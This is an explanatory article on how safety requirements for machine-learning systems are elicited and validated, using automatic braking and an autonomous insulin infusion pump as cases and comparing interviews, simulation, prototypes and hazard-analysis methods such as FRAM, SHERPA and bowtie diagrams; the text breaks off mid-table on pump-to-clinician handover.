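# Eliciting and Validating Safety Requirements for AI Systems through Interviews, Simulation and Prototypes

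## What is a safety requirement, and why is it hard to write one for a system that learns?

A safety requirement is a statement of what a system, or the people and organisation around it, must do or avoid so that harm stays acceptably unlikely. One example is "a nurse can stop the insulin pump by hand at any moment". Another is "nobody supervises the pump without training in its limits", which places no demand on the software. Engineers write safety requirements before and during development, design the system to satisfy them, and later test it against them. Requirements engineering, a branch of software engineering, is the work of finding, writing, checking and revising requirements.

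Engineers can often derive the requirements for a device from documents and physics when it works in a closed and well-understood setting. This is harder for a system that works in a hospital ward or on city streets, because no one can describe those settings completely in advance. Developers therefore interview stakeholders, watch them work in staged situations and let them try prototypes. A stakeholder is anyone who uses, supervises, builds, regulates or is affected by the system.

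| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Finding out requirements from people, documents and observed work, including needs that nobody states when asked | An analyst on a night shift notices that nurses silence alarms while they wash a patient |
| Validation | Checking that the requirements are the right ones for the people and the setting | Nurses try a mock-up and explain that a stop button alone is no use to them: they also need to set the dose by hand |
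| Verification | Checking that a system meets the requirements as written | A tester presses the stop button a thousand times and times the response |
| Hazard | A state or event that can lead to harm | The pump goes on delivering insulin after the patient's feeding has stopped |
| Operational design domain | The stated set of conditions in which a system is meant to work safely | Motorways, in daylight and dry weather |

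The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes verification as checking whether engineers built the system correctly, and validation as checking whether they built the right system. For example, a hospital pump might pass every test, including sounding an alarm within two seconds as required, but still be wrong for a ward where staff already hear so many alarms that they ignore them.

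### World, machine and requirement

In 1997 the software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson published "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering", which separates three kinds of statement. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course page, gives the paper's definitions. A requirement, R, expresses what the customer wants to be true of the world because of the machine. Domain assumptions, D, describe how the world is without the machine or in spite of it. A specification, S, describes what the machine itself must do, in terms that a builder can implement directly. The three belong together in one relation:

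D, S ⊨ R

The symbol ⊨ means "entails", so R is true in every situation where D and S are both true. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes E instead of D and requires that R can be deduced from E and S without knowing anything more about the environment. D must therefore include any fact about roads, weather or human habits on which the argument depends. Zave puts the 1997 paper's lesson about requirements bluntly: "the environment is not the most important thing--it is the only thing".

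Take a car with automatic braking, with figures chosen for illustration.

- R: the car does not hit a pedestrian who is crossing ahead of it.
- S: when the detector reports a pedestrian 15 metres ahead or closer, full braking starts within half a second.
- D: the car travels at 40 km/h or less; full braking takes 7 metres per second off its speed every second; the detector reports every pedestrian who comes within 15 metres; nobody steps out closer than that.

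At 40 km/h the car covers 11.1 metres a second. It rolls 5.6 metres before the brakes act and then takes v²/2a, or 11.1² ÷ (2 × 7) = 8.8 metres, to stop. The total is 14.4 metres, so the car halts about 60 centimetres short of the pedestrian and the entailment holds. If rain reduces the braking to 4 metres per second every second, the car needs 21 metres to stop but has only 15, and it hits the pedestrian at roughly 25 km/h. The software still did everything that S required, but the clause of D about brakes and road surface was false.

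Failures of this kind are older than machine learning. In *From Worlds to Machines*, Axel van Lamsweerde describes a controller that releases a car's handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that this happens only when the driver wants to set off. Air conditioning also speeds up the engine, so on a hot day the brake may release when the driver doesn't want to move. A real case may be the Airbus A320 that got into serious trouble while landing at Warsaw in the rain. Its braking logic seems to have rested on the assumption that the wheels turn exactly when the plane is moving along the runway, but a plane can slide on a film of water without its wheels turning. Van Lamsweerde suggests taking the assumptions one at a time, supposing each is false, and looking for circumstances that would make it so, which an engineer can do because each assumption is stated as a sentence.

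### What breaks when the machine learns

A pedestrian detector contains no such sentences. Engineers use machine learning for it because nobody can write the rule. A specification in Jackson's sense may refer only to what the machine and the world share, which here is the grid of pixel values the software receives, and no one knows how to define a pedestrian in pixels. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025), a survey from the University of York, uses "pedestrian" as its standing example of a concept that is hard to specify. One can treat the detector as part of the world, as the worked example did, but that moves the problem into D, where the clause "the detector reports every pedestrian" is sometimes false.

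According to the National Academies, the specification for a learned component is its set of training examples, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples should get a response between their labels. Training can also produce a rule that no one wanted. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. The labels can be unreliable too. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and agreed with their own earlier labels only 81% of the time on average.

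The other half of the relation fails because D, the assumptions about the environment, can never be complete. Jackson observed in 1997 that any general statement about the environment may have unlimited exceptions, and *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can list every driving situation. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) writes the consequence as D′, S ⊭ R, meaning that a system that satisfies its requirement under its designers' assumptions violates it under an equally legitimate variant, D′. The paper searches for such variants in a driving simulator. For each one, the developer has three possible repairs: change the machine, restate the requirement, or make the assumptions explicit and narrower, for instance by ruling out extreme fog.

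An operational design domain narrows the assumptions, but the car must then recognise when it has left the domain. The National Academies describe a driver-assistance system confined to freeways, daytime and good weather, which would need satellite positioning to tell where it is and computer vision to check for fog or rain. If the vision component is learned, it makes errors, so the car can't reliably detect when conditions are no longer safe. Surprises can also occur inside the domain, because new kinds of vehicle appear on ordinary roads in good weather.

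Assumptions about what pedestrians wear are easy to overlook. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three small 2023-model SUVs at 40 km/h towards a mannequin crossing in the dark, varying the street lighting and the mannequin's clothes. The cars hit the mannequin in 59% of 167 trials. The Subaru hit it once, the Honda in 84% of its trials and the Mazda in 88%. When the mannequin wore black with reflective strips at the joints, a pattern that helps human drivers recognise a walking figure, the Honda and the Mazda did not slow at all, although both had slowed for plain black clothes under some lighting. Kidd and Spivey could not explain why, so the result does not prove a gap in the training data. It does show that an argument for the safety of these cars would need a clause about reflective clothing, which few people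 would think to write.

Newer cars generally do better. In tests of four vehicles by the motoring organisation AAA, summarised in the AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*, night-time pedestrian avoidance rose from zero in 2019 to 60% in 2025. The effect of high-visibility clothing still ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

### What practitioners find hard

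People who build such systems describe the same difficulties. For *Requirements and Software Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues held seven group interviews with 19 practitioners from five companies between December 2021 and April 2022. The participants all worked on driving automation and included product owners, test engineers, data scientists and a system safety engineer. The researchers recruited them through open calls to the Swedish car industry, their own contacts, and contacts of those contacts.

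Participants commonly complained about fixing requirements at the outset. One rejected the classical method of breaking requirements down step by step, because "it will be impossible to capture the behavior of autonomous vehicle with requirements". That participant's team starts with a rough goal, such as a route it wants to drive, builds a first version, and learns from tests how the car should behave. Others still break requirements down, but the method works less well for the learned parts of the system. An engineer can estimate how accurate the detector must be for the car to brake in time, but working out how precisely people must then draw boxes around pedestrians in the training images involves several teams. Clients also sometimes set clear accuracy targets that their own data cannot support.

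Edge cases, the rare situations that matter most for safety, came up in six of the seven interviews. They confuse the people who label the data, who must decide, for example, which lane a car is in during a lane change. They are also too dangerous to stage on a road, and too little real data exists to simulate them convincingly. All seven interviews touched on the operational design domain, and several participants raised the problem of detecting when the car enters or leaves it. One said that restricting the domain deliberately gives up function for safety.

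These counts show who raised a subject, not who agreed about it, and colleagues in a group interview influence one another. The interviews also predate much of the current technology. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (2026), Saeeda and Abraham interviewed 13 practitioners and 3 researchers between March and June 2025. By then the main worry was that teams retrain models and replace sensors faster than they revise the documents, until the written requirements no longer describe what the system does. Both studies come from Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg and draw heavily on Swedish industry, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent samples. Outside the car industry, *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (2026) cites a survey of 188 practitioners in which unclear goals and low customer engagement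 were common problems, and project leaders and data scientists did most of the requirements work.

### Where the methods stand

There is no accepted replacement for the written specification yet. Shahbeigi and Hawkins consider a complete specification impractical and favour a partial one, in which developers state the constraints they can, set requirements on the data (that it be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced), and monitor the running system for whatever remains. They leave open how much partial specification is enough. Even robustness, the ability to keep working when conditions vary, has no agreed formal definition. Performance scores are of limited help, since a detector that finds a high share of pedestrians may still miss one at risk of being hit. Existing assurance methods, including York's own AMLAS, call for safety requirements on learned components but don't explain in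 detail how to write them. The survey doesn't describe how the literature was searched, so the gaps it reports are somewhat less certain than those of a systematic review.

The National Academies propose starting from a catalogue of scenarios, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing, and specifying for each one how much training data the component needs and along which dimensions the data must vary. To validate the requirements themselves, they suggest that several teams write them independently and then compare. Good agreement would be a sign that the requirements are sound, though teams with the same training may well share the same blind spots. According to their report, learned components currently fall short of safety-critical standards, and some of the assumptions behind their validity, above all that the data covers every important kind of variation, cannot be checked before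 deployment.

Developers of systems built on language models, such as chatbots, increasingly write requirements as tests. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes requirements made up of reference datasets, scoring rubrics and pass thresholds, which a team uses to test the system throughout its life. This makes verification almost automatic, but the team still has to validate that the rubric rewards the right behaviour, which rerunning the tests cannot show.

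### Asking the people involved

Someone outside the development team has to judge whether the requirements are right. For healthcare, the University of York's *Validation of safety requirements* proposes that stakeholder input, through interviews or simulation for example, can be used to both elicit and validate safety requirements. It describes this as one way of doing so, "though not the only one, nor even a standalone approach". The approach is best suited to questions of training and human-machine interaction.

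The example is an autonomous infusion pump for intensive care, which researchers have also interviewed clinicians about. Stakeholders might ask that staff keep practising their core skills so they can take over when the pump fails, learn enough about AI to spot its mistakes, and be able to override the pump by hand. They might also ask for alerts that keep staff informed without overwhelming them. These requests all concern people. In terms of the relation above, clinicians know a lot about R and the parts of D that describe their own work, but they cannot tell a developer how many patient records a glucose model needs.

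The University of York guidance also suggests showing stakeholders a prototype to find out how far it meets the requirements. By the definitions given earlier, this is closer to verification than validation. Validation would mean asking the same clinicians whether a manual override, as written, is what they need when a patient deteriorates. Going back to the people who supplied a requirement can reveal that an analyst misunderstood them, but it is a weaker check on whether they were right about their own ward.

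"Simulation" in the guidance could mean more than one thing, and the type of simulation affects what conclusions the results can support. In a participant simulation, researchers record what real people do in a staged working situation. For example, nurses and doctors might care for a mannequin patient while a mock pump misreads the blood sugar. This provides evidence about how people behave, but the evidence is limited because everyone knows the situation is staged.

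A computer simulation needs no participants. It models the system and its surroundings in software, and can run through situations such as a child crossing from the left in heavy rain. It can test more situations, and more dangerous ones, than any test track allows, but it includes only what its programmers put in. One engineer in the study by Habibullah and colleagues doubted that performance figures from synthetic scenes would hold on the road. Another thought it would take more real data to prove synthetic camera data fit for validation than to validate without synthetic data.

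A simulated stakeholder is a language model prompted to answer as a particular kind of person would, such as an intensive-care nurse on a night shift. The output can read like an interview transcript, but it doesn't record anyone's experience of that shift. A team that wants to rely on it has to compare it with real nurses' answers.

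## What do interviews about a system that does not exist yet produce?

York's advice on the infusion pump came out of interviews about a machine that had not been built. In *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Sujan, White and colleagues (2022) report 26 interviews, held between May and November 2019, about a pump that would use AI to manage a patient's insulin. They chose intravenous drugs because errors are common with them, citing studies that found administration errors to be five times as likely with intravenous doses as with others. The interviews concerned an English hospital whose intensive care unit has 16 beds, about 100 nurses and 1,300 patients a year. A patient there may be on six to twelve infusions at once.

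### One patient, three pumps

Few people can comment on a machine they can't picture, so the team wrote a scenario describing a patient's care at three levels of technology. The patient is 68, has type 2 diabetes, and needs fast-acting insulin through a vein after pneumonia led to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

| Level | What the pump does | What the nurse does |
|---|---|---|
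| Manual | Delivers insulin at the rate the nurse enters | Checks about 70 pieces of information by hand, programmes and starts the pump, reviews blood sugar results and adjusts the rate by the clinical protocol |
| Automated | Makes the checks by barcode, programmes itself and selects its rate limits, with no final human confirmation | Steps in when the system flags a known factor, such as steroid treatment, that may make the standard protocol ineffective |
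| Autonomous | Selects the protocol that best fits the patient's records, measures blood sugar continuously, and changes the rate within preset limits, sometimes in advance | The scenario gives the nurse no stated task |

Insulin suited the purpose because lay people understand blood sugar and the clinical protocol is fairly simple. One weakness of the scenario for safety work is that the pump functions correctly at every level. The scenario includes no blocked line, false reading or lost network connection, so anyone who wanted to talk about failure had to think of an example.

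The 26 participants were four former intensive-care patients, 13 hospital staff, five technology developers and four regulators. The hospital staff were four intensive-care nurses (two of them senior), three education staff, two pharmacists, an anaesthetic trainee, and managers responsible for business, IT and equipment. No patients' relatives took part. A clinician on the project approached the patients and staff, and the chief investigator approached the developers and regulators.

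Each interview lasted 20 to 45 minutes and was semi-structured, meaning the interviewer worked from a list of topics but could follow up on whatever the person raised. The questions covered the person's background, then the pump's effect on patients' experience, its effect on working practices, what would assure the person that it was safe, how regulators should treat it, and how a hospital should investigate incidents. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), an interview study of AI agents in healthcare, began by asking people for their own definitions of agency, then put technical questions to developers and questions about daily use to clinicians. A shared scenario makes answers easier to compare, but everyone then discusses the researchers' idea of the machine.

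Sujan and colleagues finished all the interviews before analysing any, so analysis of the early ones could not shape the later ones. They read the transcripts, attached codes (short labels for what a passage is about), wrote a memo on each interview, and grouped the codes into themes using mind maps. They coded what people said openly and did not look for hidden meanings. They acknowledge that the grouping reflects their own choices. The five themes largely follow the topic guide, so the team learned more from the details than from the themes themselves.

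### What people talked about

The first theme was the pump's advantages and disadvantages, including its effect on patients. Some staff and patients were positive about AI in general, and people in every group thought it could reduce the errors that tired or distracted staff make. One patient explained that many people accept whatever the National Health Service endorses. Such acceptance reflects trust in the institution and is not evidence about the pump. Other participants expected new errors, because the pump would have information about only part of the patient's situation. All four patients valued the company of nurses, and one said they would feel lost even knowing that the machines were doing a good job.

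The second theme, interaction between people and the AI, covered training, control, alerts and trust. York's published requirements come from this part of the material. Staff had seen colleagues lose skills when earlier systems arrived. A developer compared the nurse's new role to monitoring a nuclear power plant from a control room.

Participants thought existing safety assurance practice for medical devices was a good start: independent review, a clear statement of intended use, and records that an auditor can trace. A pump that keeps learning after approval was a newer problem. Developers could monitor it continuously, or lock the algorithm used on the ward and retrain a copy elsewhere. One regulator wanted to know how the developers had cleaned the training data, how often the system gave false positives and false negatives, and what each kind of error would cause.

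The fourth theme was regulation. One participant estimated that about 80% of what manufacturers do for medical devices would carry over to AI, leaving perhaps 20% for new standards. The last theme was incident investigation. Several people expected the pump's logs to be more reliable than human memory, but some worried about how investigators would use them. A nurse imagined explaining a death to a coroner: "Is it good enough to say well the pump didn't tell me?"

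### From a remark to a requirement

Neither the paper nor the York guidance traces each requirement to particular remarks, but the requirements and remarks are worded similarly enough to reconstruct some of the steps between them.

Several participants expected the pump to save nursing time. One intensive-care nurse disagreed: "I don't spend ten minutes just looking at my pumps." The nurse checks them while assessing the patient, so automatic adjustment would probably free only seconds. Sujan and colleagues add that these moments are a chance to talk to and look at the patient and keep track of the whole situation. If the pump adjusts itself, the nurse has one less occasion to do this and may lose some situation awareness, the human-factors term for perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what is likely to happen next. The corresponding York requirement is that feedback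 and alerts shall give clinicians "an awareness of what the AI is doing".

The nurse was talking about awareness of the patient, but the requirement covers awareness of the pump. A screen that listed every dose change would meet it, and a nurse could read that screen without going near the bed. A requirement closer to the remark would apply to the ward and have a nurse examine the patient and review the pump at the same time, at set intervals, even if the pump has reported no problem.

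The alert requirement arose in a similar way. A member of staff who worked in education described a plan to give one or two millilitres of insulin an hour, under a regime that goes up to four. In this scenario, the pump has already reached four, and after 15 minutes the patient's blood sugar is still 25, several times the normal level. The staff member asked whether the pump would go up to six, then eight, then twelve, and added, "At what point does it say, there's something really not happening right here?"

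This contains two questions: how much insulin the pump may ever give, and when it must call for help. The York guidance addresses the second with the sentence "The design shall determine clearly when an alert is raised." The designers must therefore choose the threshold, which is reasonable because someone in a half-hour interview can see that a threshold is needed without knowing where it should be. A maximum dose would have to come from other work, such as the same project's separate hazard analysis.

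Some of the most useful remarks led to none of York's six requirements. The same member of staff listed things that can disturb a septic patient's blood sugar: steroids, adrenaline, the start of feeding, a stop in feeding when the patient vomits, and even the fluid in which a drug is mixed, because some drugs come in 5% dextrose, which is sugar. In Jackson's relation, these facts about the environment belong in D. If the designers assumed that sugar reaches the patient only through feeding, their pump could misjudge a patient who receives several drugs in dextrose. They could easily write a matching requirement that the pump receive a record of every infusion's carrier fluid and every change in feeding, and alert the nurse if that record is missing. The guidance may leave this out because its examples concern training and interaction.

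The six requirements also leave out the patients' wish for company. It does appear in a separate list of six recommendations on the project's page, the University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)*, which advises developers to consider the patient's experience and relationship with clinicians. Neither list answers the nurse's question about the coroner.

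### Can anyone check the six requirements?

The University of York guidance gives three requirements on training and three on autonomy, feedback and trust. Only some contain "shall", the word engineers conventionally use to mark an obligation. The requirements on core skills and on autonomy instead describe what clinicians need, without specifying who must provide it.

| Requirement, in short | What someone could check | What is missing |
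|---|---|---|
| Clinicians maintain core clinical skills, so that they can take over if the pump fails | Whether staff practise, and whether they can manage insulin by hand | Which skills, how often, and what counts as a pass |
| Clinicians have a baseline understanding of AI and its limitations | Whether staff took the course, and whether they can spot faults in examples | Which faults, and how many people must spot them |
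| Training addresses over-reliance on AI | Whether the course covers the subject | Any measure of how staff rely on the pump afterwards |
| Clinicians maintain their autonomy, for instance through a manual override | Whether the override works | How quickly it must work, and what remaining "in charge" means apart from the button |
| Feedback and alerts keep clinicians aware of what the AI is doing, without overload | Whether the design document states when an alert occurs | A limit on the number of alerts, and a measure of awareness |
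| Clinicians can build trust in the AI, with training, feedback and gradual introduction in low-risk areas | Whether the hospital introduced the pump gradually | How much trust is right, and which uses in intensive care are low-risk |

An inspector could confirm that the hospital ran the courses and that the override works, but not that staff can take over or that they question the pump when they should. This problem is common in "high-level" requirements, which is York's term for the ones on autonomy and control. Someone has to refine them before a tester can use them.

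The trust requirement also treats trust as something to increase, so a hospital could meet it with an untrustworthy pump. This is in tension with the requirement on over-reliance. Both could be replaced by a requirement for appropriate trust, meaning that staff accept the pump's dose when it is right and override it when it is wrong. A tester could then mix correct and incorrect doses in an exercise and count how often staff override a correct dose or accept an incorrect one.

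The alert requirement needs a limit on the number of alerts because intensive care is already noisy. Sujan and colleagues cite an estimate that a member of staff may be exposed to more than 1,000 alarms in a shift. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a review of research on such alarms, reports earlier observational studies in which between about 72% and 99% of alarms required no action. Those figures are for patient monitors, but the pump would sound in the same room.

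A checkable version of the alert requirement might have four parts. All the numbers here are invented for illustration and have no clinical basis.

- If the pump has raised the insulin rate twice in a row, and an hour after the first increase blood sugar has fallen by less than 2 millimoles per litre, the pump alerts the nurse within one minute and holds the rate until a clinician confirms or changes it.
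- The alert shows the current rate, the last three changes and the blood sugar readings behind them.
- Over a month on the ward, the pump raises on average no more than two alerts per patient in a 12-hour shift, and at least half of them lead a nurse to do something.
- In a staged shift, at least nine nurses in ten can tell, after ten seconds at the pump, whether the rate has gone up, gone down or stayed the same over the past hour.

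The staff member's question now has an answer. Suppose blood sugar is 25 at 14:00, when the pump's rate rises from four to six millilitres an hour. The rate rises to eight at 14:30, and at 15:00 blood sugar is 24. Because it has fallen by only 1, the alert must sound by 15:01 and the rate must stay at eight. A tester can feed these readings to the pump on a bench, then repeat the test with a final reading of 22.5 to check that this alert does not sound. Testing the limit on the number of alerts requires data from a ward, and testing awareness requires real nurses.

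The one-hour window is a compromise. With a 15-minute window, as in the staff member's example, the pump would alert staff sooner, but the insulin would have had little time to work, so the alert would probably sound for many patients who were doing well. Nurses can explain whether late or unnecessary alerts would be easier to tolerate, but estimating how often each would happen requires patient data.

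This version could still be wrong. If a faulty sensor keeps reporting 25, the patient's real blood sugar may be falling fast. A pump that holds the rate at eight millilitres an hour until a nurse arrives would pass the test but could harm the patient. An intensive-care nurse who reads the draft might notice this.

Checkable rules also depend on judgements that people make differently. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026) develops four rules for the replies of mental-health chatbots. One requires the reply to include a recognised crisis resource, such as a helpline, when a conversation involves a crisis or self-harm. The team drafted the rules from published guidelines, and two of its members, both trainees in clinical psychology, corrected and finalised them. A program can apply such a rule consistently, but someone or something must first judge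 whether there is a crisis. The two trainees separately rated the same 94 items. Their ratings for the crisis-resource rule agreed on 80 items. They gave exactly the same severity to only 59, although they were within one level of each other on 89.

### How well interviews work

Interviews compare well with other ways of questioning people. Dieste and Juristo (2011), in *Systematic review and aggregation of empirical studies on elicitation techniques*, combined 30 empirical studies that tested 43 techniques. Dieste, Lopez and Ramos updated this line of work in *Updating a Systematic Review about Selection of Software Requirements Elicitation Techniques* and concluded that interviews were the most effective technique in most situations. They also found that structured interviews, with questions fixed in advance, were more effective than unstructured ones. Laddering was nearly as effective.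 In this technique, the analyst uses the person's answers to build a hierarchy of concepts, for example from "infusion problem" down to "blocked line". Sorting cards into groups and thinking aloud during a task were less effective.

This evidence is old and only partly relevant. The studies differed too much for a proper meta-analysis, so the reviewers mostly counted how many had results in the same direction. Only three of the nine papers added in the update contributed to the combined findings. One of the three was about marketing research, and another appeared in a journal of wood science. Interviewing people about a subject they already know is also easier than interviewing them about a pump they have never seen.

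Preparation seems to matter more than the interviewer's experience. *Visibility of Domain Elements in the Elicitation Process* (2024) cites an experiment in which inexperienced analysts with a structured interview did better than experienced analysts without one. The structured interview appears to have drawn on a model of the subject, so the novices may have benefited from the knowledge built into their questions. For the pump, a clinician could help in a similar way by contributing to the topic guide, for instance by adding a question about what happens when feeding stops.

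In a newer comparison at a German IT consultancy, *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?*, Klünder (2025) used 18 interviews, two focus groups and a survey of 188 people to collect needs for explanations of personnel-management software. Interviews produced the most distinct needs per participant for the time spent. The survey produced the most needs overall, but with a lot of repetition, and Klünder recommends using both interviews and surveys. The number of needs is a limited measure for safety, because one remark about dextrose may matter more than twenty about screen layout.

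The pump interviews are strongest where people describe what they have seen, and they contain details a developer would struggle to find in a device manual. The nurse knew how pump checks fit into an assessment, and the staff member knew which drugs disturb blood sugar. Clinicians reported watching colleagues lose skills as a side effect of earlier technology. People are also the best source on what worries them about their own role, such as who will take the blame.

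Predictions deserve less weight. The staff member who said "I worry that people will become complacent" was guessing how other people would treat a pump that none of them had used. The guess is plausible, since researchers have described over-reliance on automation for decades, but the interview adds little to their findings. Staff also suggested that a manual override would help them feel in control, but that isn't evidence that they would use it in time. What people do in a staged situation can differ from what they said they would do or need.

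Sometimes people can't answer at all. Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, followed a Norwegian team that had built a system to predict an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a video. The developers asked hospital clinicians which explanations they would need before they could trust it. The clinicians struggled to imagine the system, even with mock-ups, and were focused on their patients. The developers had also wrongly assumed that clinicians would want technical details about the model. The clinicians gave useful answers only once they could see real predictions. The study was small, with three clinicians and nine infants, but it is a reason to be careful with the pump interviews. People in those interviews had only a description to work from, and someone who can't say what they need may still give an answer to be polite.

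Interviews can also miss rare events. In a unit with 1,300 patients a year, a problem that affects one patient in a thousand occurs about once a year, and most of the 100 nurses will not see it. Interviewees may also ask for sensible things that don't go far enough. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) reports that early requirements for smooth movement of the robot's arm and control by the radiographer were not enough to prevent hazards from premature movement, interruptions or a patient who moves.

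Recent interviews about other medical AI have produced requests much like those for the pump. *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology* reports interviews with 20 clinicians about AI-controlled brain stimulators, which measure brain activity and adjust their own output. Seven raised the need for clearly defined safety boundaries, for example to prevent outputs that could be dangerous while a patient is driving. Several wanted limits that the device could not exceed. The difficult part is deciding which level of stimulation is safe, since such a limit is easy to test once someone has set it.

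*Automated video-based AVPU assessment within a FHIR-enabled clinical decision support framework* describes Consc.ia, a system that rates a patient's level of consciousness from video. Its developers spoke to doctors, nurses, paramedics and others, and one resulting requirement was that the system must not add cognitive burden during time-critical assessment. That is as hard to check as York's wording on alert fatigue. Clinicians in different specialties keep asking for control, firm limits and less distraction, so another round of general interviews would probably produce the same requests. Questions about particular situations, such as what a nurse does when a patient on insulin starts to vomit, seem more likely to uncover something new.

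Nobody can tell from the pump study how much it missed. Sujan and colleagues did not aim for data saturation, the point at which further interviews stop producing new themes, and they cite methodologists who question whether saturation is a useful goal for this kind of analysis. Stopping at 26 is defensible when the aim is to describe people's views, but it leaves a gap in a list of safety requirements. Suppose one member of staff in ten knows about a particular problem with infusions. If the researchers had picked their 13 staff at random, the chance that none of them knew about it would be 0.9¹³, or about 25%. The real sample wasn't random, and a person who knows about a problem may not think of it in a half-hour interview.

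All the staff and patients also came from one hospital, and the interviews took place before the pandemic and three years before ChatGPT. Sujan and colleagues acknowledge that attitudes may have changed since and may differ between countries. Clinical practice also varies. In *Variability in Intravenous Insulin Infusion Management in Italian Intensive Care Units*, a national survey, nurses reported starting insulin infusions at different blood sugar levels, measuring blood sugar in different ways and checking it at different intervals until it stabilises. A rule about when the pump should call a nurse might therefore suit one unit and be wrong for another.

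## How are people's accounts of their work turned into hazards and constraints?

Practice varies within a single hospital unit too, often because staff depart from the prescribed procedure. Human-factors researchers call work as rules and managers describe it "work-as-imagined", and work as people carry it out "work-as-done". *Human Factors of Using Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Sujan, Furniss and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from the infusion pump project. A nurse realises that a patient will probably need insulin that nobody has prescribed, and finds the doctor, who gives a verbal order and writes the prescription later. Nurses sometimes gave a drug with no prescription and asked the doctor for one afterwards. They weighed how risky the drug seemed, how urgent it was, whether a doctor was free and what else they had to do. This breaks the protocol but helps the unit run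 smoothly.

A developer who had read only the protocol might write the requirement "the pump shall not start without an electronic prescription". On the ward, the patient would get insulin late, or staff would work around the rule. Sujan and colleagues suggest that the pump require an electronic prescription but let the nurse override this, and then remind the doctor to complete the prescription.

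The override carries a risk, because a written prescription is also a check on the drug and the dose. Even when it is known that staff take a shortcut and why, someone still has to work out what could go wrong. The pump project compared FRAM, SHERPA and bowtie analysis as methods for doing this.

### Functions, errors and barriers

An analyst using the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) first divides the work into functions, meaning activities with a purpose. Each function has up to six aspects: input, output, precondition, resource, control and time. For "start the insulin", the precondition is a prescription, the control is the clinical protocol, the resources include a nurse and a pump, and the output is insulin flowing into the patient. The analyst then asks how each function varies in practice, traces how its output affects other functions, and looks for ways to monitor or manage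 the variation.

*Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration* (Furniss, Nelson and colleagues, 2020) applied FRAM to intensive care. IVTeam's summary of the study, *Applying functional resonance analysis method FRAM to intravenous infusion practices*, mentions seven functional areas. Staff gave drugs before a prescription existed, double-checked to different degrees, and sometimes used a vein site that showed early signs of infection. Furniss and colleagues did not consider this variation good or bad in itself. Staff need room to adapt when the demands on them conflict.

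Variations can also combine. Suppose a nurse starts insulin on a verbal order during a busy night, and a colleague does only a quick double check. Either shortcut alone might be harmless, but with both, nobody compares the dose with a written order. An analyst who lists only single errors could easily miss this combination.

The Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA), which dates from the nuclear industry of the 1980s, produces such a list. The analyst breaks a task into steps and sub-steps, then checks each one against a catalogue of 24 errors, such as "check omitted", "right action on wrong object" or "wrong information communicated". For every credible error, a group of experts suggests the consequences, the conditions that make it more likely, and a remedy. For the pump, the experts were a consultant anaesthetist, an intensive-care nurse and a pharmacist.

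*What kinds of insights do Safety-I and Safety-II approaches provide?* (Sujan, Lounsbury and colleagues, 2024) applies both SHERPA and FRAM to the care of patients in a 54-bed English surgical emergency unit who get worse after surgery. For the step of measuring vital signs, the SHERPA table lists the error as a nurse measuring them late or not at all, gives workload, staffing and missing equipment as contributing conditions, and recommends enough staff and equipment. The FRAM analysis found that a nurse may delay a measurement to let a patient sleep or to see someone sicker. Doctors who are worried about a patient may also ask for more frequent measurements and an earlier call for help. An alarm for late measurements based only on the SHERPA table would also sound when a nurse had a good reason for the delay.

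SHERPA can also force a problem into the wrong category. In the same table, a failure to transfer a patient to intensive care appears as "information not communicated", although the condition listed beside it is that no bed is free. The column for improvements is blank. FRAM's recommendations, such as changing the layout of the workspace so that staff talk more, address wider causes but may be beyond a project team's authority. A FRAM model also grows quickly, because each function leads to others, and it usually contains less detail than a SHERPA analysis about how someone uses a device's screen.

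A bowtie diagram shows the top event, the moment when control is lost, in the middle. Threats that could cause it are on the left, and possible consequences are on the right. The analyst draws barriers along the connecting lines, on the left to prevent the top event and on the right to limit the harm.

As a made-up example, a simple bowtie for the pump might have "blood sugar falls dangerously low" in the middle. The threats include a stop in feeding and a sensor that reads too high. The barriers on the left are a maximum insulin rate and a nurse's check, and those on the right are a low-sugar alarm and a nurse who gives glucose. Drawing the bowtie shows that the alarm doesn't protect against the faulty sensor if it depends on the same sensor, and that both sides rely on a nurse who may be busy with another patient. The diagram doesn't show why people skip a barrier. It also has a single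 box for "double check", even though Furniss and colleagues found that staff double-check to different degrees.

### When the pump hands over to a person

The project's 2020 analysis combined a SHERPA study, a map of the future process with the AI pump, and interviews with ten more clinicians. One result was a requirement for handover, when the pump can no longer manage and a clinician must take control. Sujan and colleagues divide it into when to hand over, to whom, what to hand over and how. In their example, the pump predicts that it won't be able to control the patient's blood sugar, so it places an alert on the electronic record, sounds an alarm and prompts the nurse to take over. The nurse can then review the reason for the handover, the pump's past doses and its forecast.

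The draft below turns the four parts into text that a tester could use. The numbers are invented, as before.

| Part | Question for clinicians | Draft requirement |
|---|---|---|
| When | Should the pump wait until it has failed, or warn earlier? | The pump asks for a handover when it detects an internal fault, or when it forecasts that blood sugar will still be out of range in an hour at the highest permitted rate |
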